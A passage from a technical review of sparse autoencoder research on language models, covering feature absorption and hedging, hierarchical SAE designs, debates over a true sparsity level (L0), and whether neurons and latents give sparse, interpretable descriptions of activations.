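To study real SAEs, Zhang and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They preregistered a prediction that a measure of merging would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated threshold. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed a measure that compares how well the dictionary matches a family's shared direction and its children's directions. On families they had set aside, this measure gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. These later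 results are encouraging, but they come from one small model, and the researchers chose the new measure after the first had failed. These SAEs also have a fixed number of active latents and no explicit λ, so the threshold itself remains untested in them.

### Hedging

An SAE with too few latents has a different problem with correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two orthogonal features. The parent feature was active on 25% of inputs, and the child was active on a fifth of those. Ideally the latent would represent only the parent, but it also included a child component about a quarter as large as the parent component.

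This happens for the same reason as the tilted direction in the table above. Adding a little of the child's direction to the latent reduces the error on inputs with both features by more than it increases the error on inputs with only the parent. With the densities in this experiment, the best direction has a child component 0.24 times as large as the parent's, close to what the trained latent learned. The researchers call this hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent it, because the child never occurs without the parent and so never activates the latent on its own.

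Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the second feature was more common in the presence of the first, the SAE's single latent mixed the two, although a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this. When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the latent learned a negative component of it, and a stronger penalty did not help. An SAE with two latents separated the features correctly in both cases.

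Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in SAEs trained on language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose components along the new latents' directions. The researchers compared the old latents with those of an otherwise identical SAE trained on the same text without the extra latents. They looked only at the directions that latents write, because absorption changes what the parent's latent reads but not what it writes.

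In Gemma 2 2B, the old latents shifted far more along the new directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, though the shift did not reach zero even with 65,536 latents. The comparison subtracts the shift along 64 random directions. This baseline is lenient because new latents tend to lie in directions where activations vary a lot, and old latents may drift along those directions for other reasons. A more convincing example comes from adding a single latent, which responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

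Changing a dictionary's size therefore replaces one problem with the other. A narrow SAE mixes child concepts into their parents' latents, while a wide SAE keeps the parents' latents from firing when the child concepts are active.

### Clusters of latents that are active together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured dependence between SAE latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of latents, they compared the number of tokens on which both were active with the number expected if the two were independent. Many pairs were active together less often than expected, and some more often. The excess co-occurrence shrank as the GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 latents.

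To find groups, they scored each pair of latents by the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. They removed the links between the lowest-scoring pairs until no group had more than 200 latents. Many of the remaining groups were coherent, such as one for the months of the year.

One group of latents in Gemma responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity. A central latent is active in every case, while others respond to specific phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". Their relative strengths follow the meaning of the phrase, so the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of" but weaker for "almost all of". The central latent behaves like a parent that stays active alongside its children. Another group, in GPT-2, responds to how far a character is from the start of the last part of a web address. Some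 clusters may therefore be pieces of a graded or many-dimensional feature instead of separate concepts.

The score misses most pairs that are strongly nested. If a parent is active on 10% of tokens and its child on 0.1%, and the child never appears without the parent, the score is only 0.01, so removing weak links would separate them. The clusters therefore mainly show concepts that overlap and have similar densities.

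Clarke and colleagues suggest that clusters decline in wider SAEs because the latents are more specific and can be active more independently. Absorption could also explain the decline, because it is more common in wider SAEs and stops parent and child latents from being active together. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the network's own features are close to independent. The remaining clusters are better evidence of dependence, because they appear even though a sparsity penalty discourages latents from being active together.

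### SAEs designed for hierarchies

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with a series of nested dictionaries to try to remove the incentive for absorption. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every level.

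If a latent for S is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in a larger one, silencing the S latent on "short" worsens the smallest dictionary's reconstruction. The larger dictionary can therefore no longer take over the S latent's role without a penalty.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words was still active on that name.

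In Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured a first-letter absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. At a rate of 0.49, a letter's latents miss about half of the tokens they should respond to, so their density is about half the feature's unless they also activate on many wrong tokens. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

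The smaller dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE are themselves narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging and absorption partly cancel, because hedging makes the parent's latent respond positively to the child's direction and absorption makes it respond negatively. To balance the two, they gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect SAE. In Gemma, setting each dictionary's weight to about three quarters of the next larger one's improved results on several benchmarks, though one benchmark had better results with higher weights. A single weight cannot always balance the errors for every family of features.

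*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. A latent with an assigned parent can be active only when that parent is. Training moves inactive latents to parents that are often active or poorly reconstructed. The loss also trains each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations more accurately. The tree prevents a child latent from turning off its assigned parent, but a latent can still have the wrong parent or none, which may be why absorption did not disappear. Tree SAEs also had many more dead latents than the other designs.

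Cao and colleagues found that joint activity alone is not enough to identify a hierarchy. One of their latents was active on 20% of tokens with no clear meaning, and many rarer latents were active only when it was. Another latent responded to words about time but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties looked like its child. They therefore also required the parent's direction to contribute to the direction of the child's concept, which they found with a linear probe. Tree SAEs contained many more pairs that met both conditions than other SAEs did, though the comparison somewhat favours them because their training encourages both.

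### A softer form of absorption

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues compared six SAE designs trained on image representations from three models. The designs included two kinds of Matryoshka SAE but not the Tree SAE. For most designs, the researchers had to infer the hierarchy by finding latents that were nearly always active when another latent was.

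This selection excludes pairs in which the child completely suppresses the parent. Even among the remaining pairs, activation strengths were often inconsistent. Parents' latents tended to be weaker when their children's latents were stronger, although one would expect strong evidence for a tennis racket to come with strong evidence for tennis. Grandien and colleagues call this weakening soft absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. An SAE with a fixed, explicit hierarchy kept parents active alongside their children, but their strengths were still poorly correlated, and many of its parent–child pairs made little sense.

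The pattern resembles the toy SAE in which a parent at full strength had a latent value of only 0.22. The Tree SAE's rule would not prevent it, because the rule requires only that the parent's value be above zero. Grandien and colleagues attribute the pattern to SAE training because the results were similar for all three image models. This is plausible, but they did not separately measure the parent's strength in the network, as the probe did for first letters. Some of the mismatch could be genuine, because a model can have stronger evidence that a picture contains an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. Nobody has yet shown that text SAEs are affected to the same degree.

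### Rewriting a hierarchy as independent features

One reply to the problem of nesting is to count whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals as the feature, instead of "dog". If the network represents a dog as "animal" plus this remainder, the remainder might be independent of "animal". Plascencia cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that found roughly this kind of orthogonal structure among hierarchically related concepts in language models. However, features with orthogonal directions can still always be active together, so this geometry does not establish independence.

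Plascencia's artificial data makes the parts independent by treating each child concept as the product of two switches, one for the parent and one that matters only when the parent is on. If "animal" has a density of 2% and "dog" has a density of 0.1%, the second switch is on 5% of the time, because 2% × 5% = 0.1%. But the second switch has no meaning on the 98% of tokens without an animal. The network's activation also contains the product of the switches, so it is no longer a sum of independent features.

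"Dog" can be written as 0.05 times "animal" plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with "animal". If both features are either 0 or 1, the remainder equals 0.95 on dogs, −0.05 on other animals and 0 elsewhere. It still depends on "animal" because it is nonzero only when an animal is present, much as image filters that share a contrast are uncorrelated but not independent. Removing the correlation also makes the feature twenty times as dense, raising its density from 0.1% to 2%.

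The network could also have separate features for dogs and for all other animals. These are never active together, so they can share a dimension in opposite directions without error. An SAE with full absorption describes activations this way. But "animal" then has no direction of its own. To detect an animal, a later layer has to combine the features for every kind of animal, and the network has to learn general facts about animals separately for each kind.

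Activations alone cannot determine which description is right, because the vector for a dog is the same in all of them, but interventions can help. The first-letter experiment favours a shared parent direction, since the "short" latent lost its effect on spelling once the S direction was removed. The evidence for WordNet families is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a child's direction to Pythia-160M's activations raised the score of the parent's category by the same median amount as adding the parent's direction. The model responds to something the family has in common, but this test cannot show whether "animal" has a direction separate from those of its children.

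## Whether activations have a true sparsity level

A token about a dog has two active animal features if the network stores "animal" and "dog" in separate directions, but only one if the network has a feature for dogs and another for all other animals. L0, the average number of active features per token, therefore depends on how the activations are described. A network has a true L0, independent of a researcher's settings, only if one description of its activations is right.

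For artificial data, the true L0 is the average number of features that the researcher's program switches on per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term in this sense and argues that SAEs for language models also have a correct L0. A correct L0 for these SAEs would require a definite set of features and a clear difference between a feature that is on and one that is off.

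Suppose 11 features at right angles are active on a token, all with the same strength. Reconstructing 90% of the activation's squared length takes 10 of them, and reconstructing 99% or 99.9% takes all 11. Now suppose the squared strengths fall off with rank r as 1/r². Reaching the same three levels then takes 6, about 60 and about 600 features. In this second case, L0 depends entirely on how much error one accepts, so it has no true value. The coefficients of natural images were closer to the second case, with many small values and no clear zeros.

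### When a sparse code is unique

Even with a known dictionary, an activation might have several equally sparse codes. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that this cannot happen if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary's directions are different enough. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If an exact code has k active entries and

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

then every other exact code for the same activation has more than k. The reason is that subtracting one code from another leaves a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Directions nearly at right angles can cancel like this only if there are many of them.

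For example, in a plane with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, the largest cosine between two directions is 0.71. The bound is therefore about 1.2, so only codes with one active entry are guaranteed to be unique. The point (2, 1) is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the diagonal. Both codes have two active entries, so neither is sparser.

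The condition is very strict for the dictionaries that researchers use on language models. With 32,768 directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, μ cannot be below about 0.02, so the bound covers at most 25 active latents. If the directions are random, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.125, and the bound covers only four.

This guarantee covers the worst case, though, and most dictionaries do better. Any 2,304 random directions in 2,304 dimensions are linearly independent, so if an activation has an exact code with up to 1,152 active entries, no other exact code is that sparse. But these uniqueness theorems apply only to exact codes. If an SAE can leave a quarter of the variance unexplained, many codes fit the activation that well, and the theorems don't rule any of them out.

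An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, which is harder than finding the code. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a result by Wu and Yu that the right dictionary is at least locally identifiable when the number of active entries is on the order of 1/μ² or less. When μ is small, this allows more active entries than the bound above, but the result only applies near the right dictionary and doesn't show that training will reach it.

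### Training with the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first trained SAEs on five features at right angles, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features active per input) was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents picked up a negative amount of its direction.

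The main experiment has 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. With its L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With L0 set to 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were affected most. With L0 set to 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

To find out why training prefers the mixed latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct dictionary and allowed it only five latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong dictionary.

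An example with two features shows how the wrong dictionary can give a lower error than the correct one. Suppose the features are at right angles, both with strength 1, and an SAE has a latent for each but may use only one at a time. Among inputs with any activity, three quarters contain one feature and a quarter contain both. The correct dictionary reconstructs single features perfectly but misses one feature of each pair, so its average error is 0.25. If each latent's direction tilts about 17 degrees towards the other feature, the error rises slightly on single features but falls much more on pairs, and the average drops to 0.17. The previous section described the same hedging in dictionaries with too few latents. Here it happens because the SAE may use too few latents at once.

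A proof in the paper shows that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training will not settle on it from any starting point. Raising L0 later may not correct the features. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong features, while one whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 ended with the right ones.

Accurate reconstruction at a low L0 is evidence that activations have some sparse structure, but these results show that below the true L0, a dictionary that mixes features has lower error than the correct one. Researchers who compare SAE designs by their error at such an L0 would therefore reject a perfect design. The features in these experiments are orthogonal, so the effect doesn't require superposition, only correlated features and an L0 below the true one.

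JumpReLU SAEs gave a more encouraging result. With these, the researcher sets a penalty on activity rather than L0 itself, and a wide range of penalties produced an L0 close to 11. This is expected if features are clearly on or off. Dropping an active feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the squared error, so a penalty well below 1 won't remove it, and a twelfth latent would have nothing left to reconstruct. If feature strengths instead varied continuously down to zero, each increase in the penalty would remove a few more latents. A similar plateau in a language model would be good evidence that its activations have a true L0.

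### An elbow near 200

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the features. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should be more alike. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of the SAE's h dictionary directions:

c = 2/(h(h − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

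In the toy model, c was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, at a range of L0 values. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also tested the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier predicts a label from only a few latents. Scores peaked near the same L0. Because the labels come from outside the SAE, this agreement is better evidence than the cosines alone, although tasks chosen by people may favour an L0 that suits fairly common concepts.

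The elbow is more useful for finding a lower limit than an optimum. Llama's curve had a clear minimum, but Gemma's had a long, shallow stretch above 200 that contained its lowest point. At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and around 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the metric mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low.

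Some features may have similar directions, such as neighbouring points on a curve or members of a family like "animal" and "dog". The correct dictionary might then not have the lowest c, but the effect would be very small. There are about 537 million pairs among 32,768 latents, so a thousand families of ten latents, with cosines of 0.5 within each family, would raise the average by only 0.00004, compared with about 0.017 for random directions. The metric therefore responds mainly to components shared by very large numbers of latents, as when a common feature is mixed into many of them. It provides little evidence about whether any particular group of rare latents is right.

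If the true L0 is closer to 200 than to 20, activations are considerably less sparse than most published SAEs suggest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0s below 100 are very common on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAEs, and several results in earlier sections come from SAEs with an L0 of 20 to 40. For a network with a million equally dense features, the compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed is about eight times as high at an L0 of 200 as at 20. Superposition would still be possible, but the network would have far fewer dimensions to spare.

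### One L0 for latents with different thresholds

L0 is a single number for a whole dictionary, so it can be correct even when the densities of individual latents are wrong. For example, if two features have densities of 10% and 1%, an SAE whose latents have densities of 6% and 5% still has the correct L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this at layer 12 of Gemma. They plotted a histogram of the dot products between training activations and the directions of BatchTopK latents. A latent that mixes many features should have a sizeable dot product with almost any input, which widens the peak around zero. The peak was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but that histogram also had a large hump of values above 10. They suspect that an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

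This reading is plausible because BatchTopK applies the same cutoff to every latent, while features probably differ in how strong a signal must be to be meaningful. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, maintained their probing scores much better at high L0. Still, a histogram over all latents cannot show which ones make up the hump. The number of active features may also vary with a token's position in the text, in which case no single L0 would suit every token, even with a perfect dictionary.

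### Comparing activations with random vectors

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, asked whether language model activations are sparser than control data put through the same procedure. Like Olshausen and Field, they solved for the best coefficients for each vector instead of training an encoder, with a penalty on total activity weighted by λ. They required the coefficients to be non-negative.

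Simply counting the nonzero coefficients worked badly, because small stray values inflated the count. Deng and colleagues preferred a measure that they call normalised loss:

(squared error + λ · sum of coefficients) / (λ · largest coefficient)

with each term averaged over the data. If reconstruction is perfect, this is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest. Three coefficients of 1 give a value of 3, whereas coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give only 1.6. The squared error adds a charge for whatever the code leaves out.

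On artificial sparse data, the measure stayed close to the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also separated three sparse datasets from three that were not sparse sums. Deng and colleagues then applied it to the token embeddings of several small models in the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families. All scored much lower than Gaussian random vectors. By this measure, activations from every layer of four BERT models were also sparse.

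Comparing embeddings with random vectors provides a control that an L0 value alone lacks, but standard Gaussian vectors are a weak control because they vary equally in every direction. Embeddings generally vary more in some directions than in others, which can lower their L0 whether or not they consist of sparse features. For example, vectors that lie mostly in ten dimensions need only about ten active directions. Gaussian vectors with the same variances and correlations as the embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

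The low scores also do not contradict an elbow near 200. A token embedding represents a vocabulary item without any context, so it presumably has fewer active features than an activation deep inside a network. Deng and colleagues also warn that the measure may deteriorate when features greatly outnumber dimensions, which is the case that matters most for superposition, because the data then starts to look Gaussian.

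### Choosing the shortest description

A lower L0 is not better in itself, because a larger dictionary can always achieve one. Suppose that each input has ten independent yes-or-no properties, each present half the time. A dictionary with ten latents, one per property, describes the inputs exactly with an L0 of 5 on average. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 1,023 possible combinations of present properties is just as exact and has an L0 of about 1, but most of its latents represent combinations of the real features rather than the features themselves.

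Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description length is less arbitrary. Description length is the total number of bits needed to write down the codes, the remaining errors and the dictionary. In the example, both codes take 10 bits per input, since ten yes-or-no answers carry the same information as one choice out of 1,024. But the dictionary with one latent per combination takes about a hundred times as many bits to write down, so the dictionary of ten properties has the shorter description. The result could change if the properties were strongly dependent. If only 16 combinations occurred, all equally often, naming one would take 4 bits, and with enough data the saving would exceed the extra bits needed for a dictionary with one latent per combination.

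In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed using this principle to choose an SAE's width and L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can only compare SAEs that reconstruct activations nearly equally well. They say it therefore cannot select an L0 for a dictionary of fixed width, because raising L0 nearly always improves reconstruction.

One could also count the bits needed to record the errors, but then the answer depends on how precisely everything is recorded. Naming 20 active latents out of 32,768 takes about 239 bits, and recording their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 160. For 200 latents, the names take about 1,754 bits and the strengths 1,600. If the errors are Gaussian, spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions and recorded to a fixed fine precision, the unexplained variance has to fall about sixfold to offset the extra bits. An SAE that explains 75% of the variance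 with 20 latents would need to explain about 96% with 200. At 4 bits per strength, a fourfold reduction is enough.

By this count, description length could easily be shortest at an L0 of 20 in a layer where directions and probing scores indicate 200. The criteria can differ because the shortest code exploits every regularity in the data, including correlations between features, and absorption is one way to do this. A code that lists the network's own features may have to use bits to state that a dog is an animal.

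### Dictionaries that disagree

If activations had one correct sparse description, SAEs trained on the same activations should converge on it, but they do so only partly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that some latents in GPT-2 almost never reappeared with another random seed, although the unstable latents from each run together covered a similar subspace.

This is evidence against a unique dictionary, or at least against the ability of SAEs to find it. It is much weaker evidence against a true L0, since two dictionaries can divide a subspace differently and still have about the same number of active latents. The instability might also come from training at the wrong L0. If the correct dictionary is not a minimum at the chosen L0, there is no particular reason to expect different runs to find the same dictionary.

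Differences between dictionary sizes are stronger evidence against a true L0. Wider dictionaries have more specific latents, such as the one for "Lily" in the previous section, and one specific latent can replace several general ones. The number of latents needed for a given accuracy therefore depends on the dictionary's width.

A true L0 would be a property of the network rather than the dictionary, so it should stop changing once a dictionary is wide enough to hold all the features. The elbow near 200 in layer 5 of Gemma and in Llama comes from dictionaries of a single width, 32,768 latents. The case for a true L0 would be much stronger if the elbow stayed near 200 in dictionaries two and four times as wide. If it kept falling as the width increased, the value of 200 would be specific to dictionaries with 32,768 latents.

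### Random networks and random directions

SAEs can also score well when trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Common aggregate scores therefore often cannot show whether an SAE has captured anything that a trained network computes. Some latents from trained networks clearly do reflect learned computation, so the problem is mainly with the aggregate scores.

The text may supply the sparse structure in a random network. Each position holds exactly one token out of a vocabulary of many thousands, which is about as sparse as data can be. Multiplying a sum of a few directions by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, with the same coefficients. The network's nonlinear parts complicate this explanation and might create sparse structure of their own. If the sparsity does come from the text, the experiment supports the claim that natural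 data is sparse, but it weakens the case for inferring learned features from a sparse code.

Another control keeps the trained network but restricts what the SAE can learn. In the 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, SAEs with nearly frozen random directions still scored well. Those directions are very unlikely to be the network's features, because for any given direction in 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. An SAE can therefore score well on such evaluations even if almost all of its directions are wrong.

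The two controls show that a good score at some chosen L0 is not evidence of a true L0, but they don't show that a true L0 doesn't exist. This problem affects Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's sweep less, because the sweep compares SAEs with one another, and raising every SAE's score by the same amount would not produce a peak. Repeating the sweep on a transformer with random weights would show whether the elbow depends on what the network has learned.

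### Sparse activity in single neurons

All these difficulties come from having to learn a dictionary, but a transformer already contains one. Each layer has a block of neurons called the MLP. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. If each neuron had one meaning and was rarely active, researchers could count neurons instead of latents, and the count would not depend on a random seed or dictionary size.

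Several reports from the autumn of 2026 argue that this is nearly the case. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* described preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Roughly 90% of neuron poles (positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The essay attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons whose meaning has extended step by step. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

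The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one still counts, as Cammarata acknowledges. The essay's evidence from vision models is more direct. InceptionV1, an image model that supplied some of the classic examples of superposition, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, but not to the size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not take on unrelated ones.

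That last observation fits the toy model better than it may seem. Elhage and colleagues' networks also merged correlated features when they had too few dimensions, and kinds of car have much in common. But the toy model also predicts that unrelated, rare features should share dimensions, and Cammarata reports finding little of this among neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether unrelated concepts share neurons by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of the token "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or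 less.

This is fairly strong evidence against arbitrary sharing. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so if two unrelated concepts shared a neuron, it would write both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The count includes only concepts that the researchers' method of reading vectors detects, so it could miss a second concept that has no obvious expression in words.

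A network can have superposition elsewhere even if some of its neurons each respond to only one feature. Shi and colleagues stress that superposition concerns the directions of features, not the behaviour of neurons. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features are not in superposition. One active feature then activates two neurons, so the activity looks twice as dense when one counts active neurons instead of active features.

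The 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If most of these neurons each represent their own feature, the residual stream receives about a hundred times as many features as it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026) holds roughly this view in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. On this account, the SAE results for the residual stream and the reports on neurons need not conflict, because they describe different parts of the network.

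Neurons also seem to be about as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing which parts of a model produce a given behaviour, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A sparse account of what a network does therefore does not always require a learned dictionary.

But counting active neurons still requires deciding whether small values count as active. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer, which happens to be the same order of magnitude as an SAE's L0 of 200.

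The share depends on which neurons one counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this test did not touch a further group of neurons that are active on every token. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if the neurons to keep were chosen from a single pool. Ordinary Gemma 3 models, where every token passes through every neuron, needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%.

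In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together. The choice of 2.9% is also a convention. The neurons in these models rarely output exactly zero, so a stricter limit on the loss would keep more of them. Using neurons removes the uncertainty about the dictionary, but turning their activity into an L0 still requires choosing an acceptable error.

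## How feature density and count vary with layer and scale

A network's architecture fixes its number of neurons, and researchers choose how many latents to train on it. The number of features the network represents is a separate quantity that nobody has measured directly. The meaning of a claim about scale therefore depends on whether it refers to the latents in a dictionary, the latents that ever activate, or the network's features.

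In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give figures for the first two. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic.

| Latents trained | Share dead | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many in use. This gap depends heavily on the training method. The GPT-4 SAE that Gao and colleagues trained is half the size of the largest dictionary but has more latents in use, about 15 million, because few of its latents are dead.

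Neither number measures how many features the network has, because an additional latent may represent a newly found feature or only split one that a smaller dictionary had already found. The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries has one latent for San Francisco, the next has two and the largest has eleven, which could be eleven features or one feature split eleven ways. The larger dictionaries also have a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest one, and these seem to represent newly found features. Some features also have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

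### Density in larger dictionaries

The densities of an SAE's latents add up to its L0, so average density has to fall as the dictionary grows if L0 stays fixed. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, includes SAEs of several widths trained with a target L0 of 150. At that L0, the average density is 0.92% with 16,384 latents and 0.014% with about a million.

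Gao and colleagues found that the most common density also falls as latents are added at fixed L0, and so does the most common importance, which they define as a latent's average squared activation. They describe both results as expected. Because L0 fixes the average number of active latents, a new latent can be active only if others are active less often, so the typical latent becomes rarer whatever the network's features are like. The decline is therefore not evidence that the network's own features are rarer than they appeared in a smaller SAE.

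SAEs behave differently when L0, the number of active latents per token, gets close to the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues' SAEs with an L0 of 512 had many dense latents, were less interpretable and no longer followed the usual scaling trends. These changes began to appear at an L0 of 256. With L0 this high, an SAE can do well by using a fixed set of directions on most tokens, much as principal component analysis does.

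The L0 needed to reach a given error depends on the number of latents in the SAE as well as on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of the number of latents and L0. By that formula, an SAE with 131,072 latents needs an L0 of about 88 to match the error of one with eight times as many latents and an L0 of 32. The formula also includes some error that remains however many latents the SAE has. At an L0 of 32, this is about 20% of the variance, and Gao and colleagues suggest that some of it might be unstructured noise.

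Rare latents are also harder to train. The number of tokens the GPT-4 SAEs needed to converge grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of latents. Because average density falls in proportion to the number of latents, the average latent in a tenfold larger dictionary gets fewer than half as many activations to learn from, even with the extra tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend has to break eventually, or latents would get almost no training signal.

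### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before an SAE has a latent for it. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), gave the model a short prompt naming each concept, and looked at the five most active latents on the last token. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation. To estimate how common each concept was, the researchers searched for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data.

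Frequently mentioned concepts nearly always had their own latent, and rarely mentioned ones usually did not. Concepts had an even chance of having one at a similar frequency in all four categories. In each dictionary, that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use, so for the largest dictionary it was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of latents in use, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. From this pattern, they expect that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

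This threshold is far below the average latent density. All three SAEs had an L0 below 300, so the average density in the largest was at most 300 in 12 million, or up to 300 times the threshold. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because a latent for a city can also activate on descriptions that don't name the city. Still, the comparison shows that average density can be a very misleading guide to the rarest features in a dictionary.

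Some of the latents counted as dead in the largest dictionary may be alive but very rare. Researchers identify dead latents using a sample of 10 million tokens, and a latent that activates on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not activating in that sample.

The relation between frequency and dictionary size could arise because the SAE saw too few examples of rare concepts or because Claude did. This experiment cannot separate the two causes, since the SAE and Claude had very similar training data. The London borough results suggest that the SAE is at least part of the problem. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

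### How manifolds could use up latents

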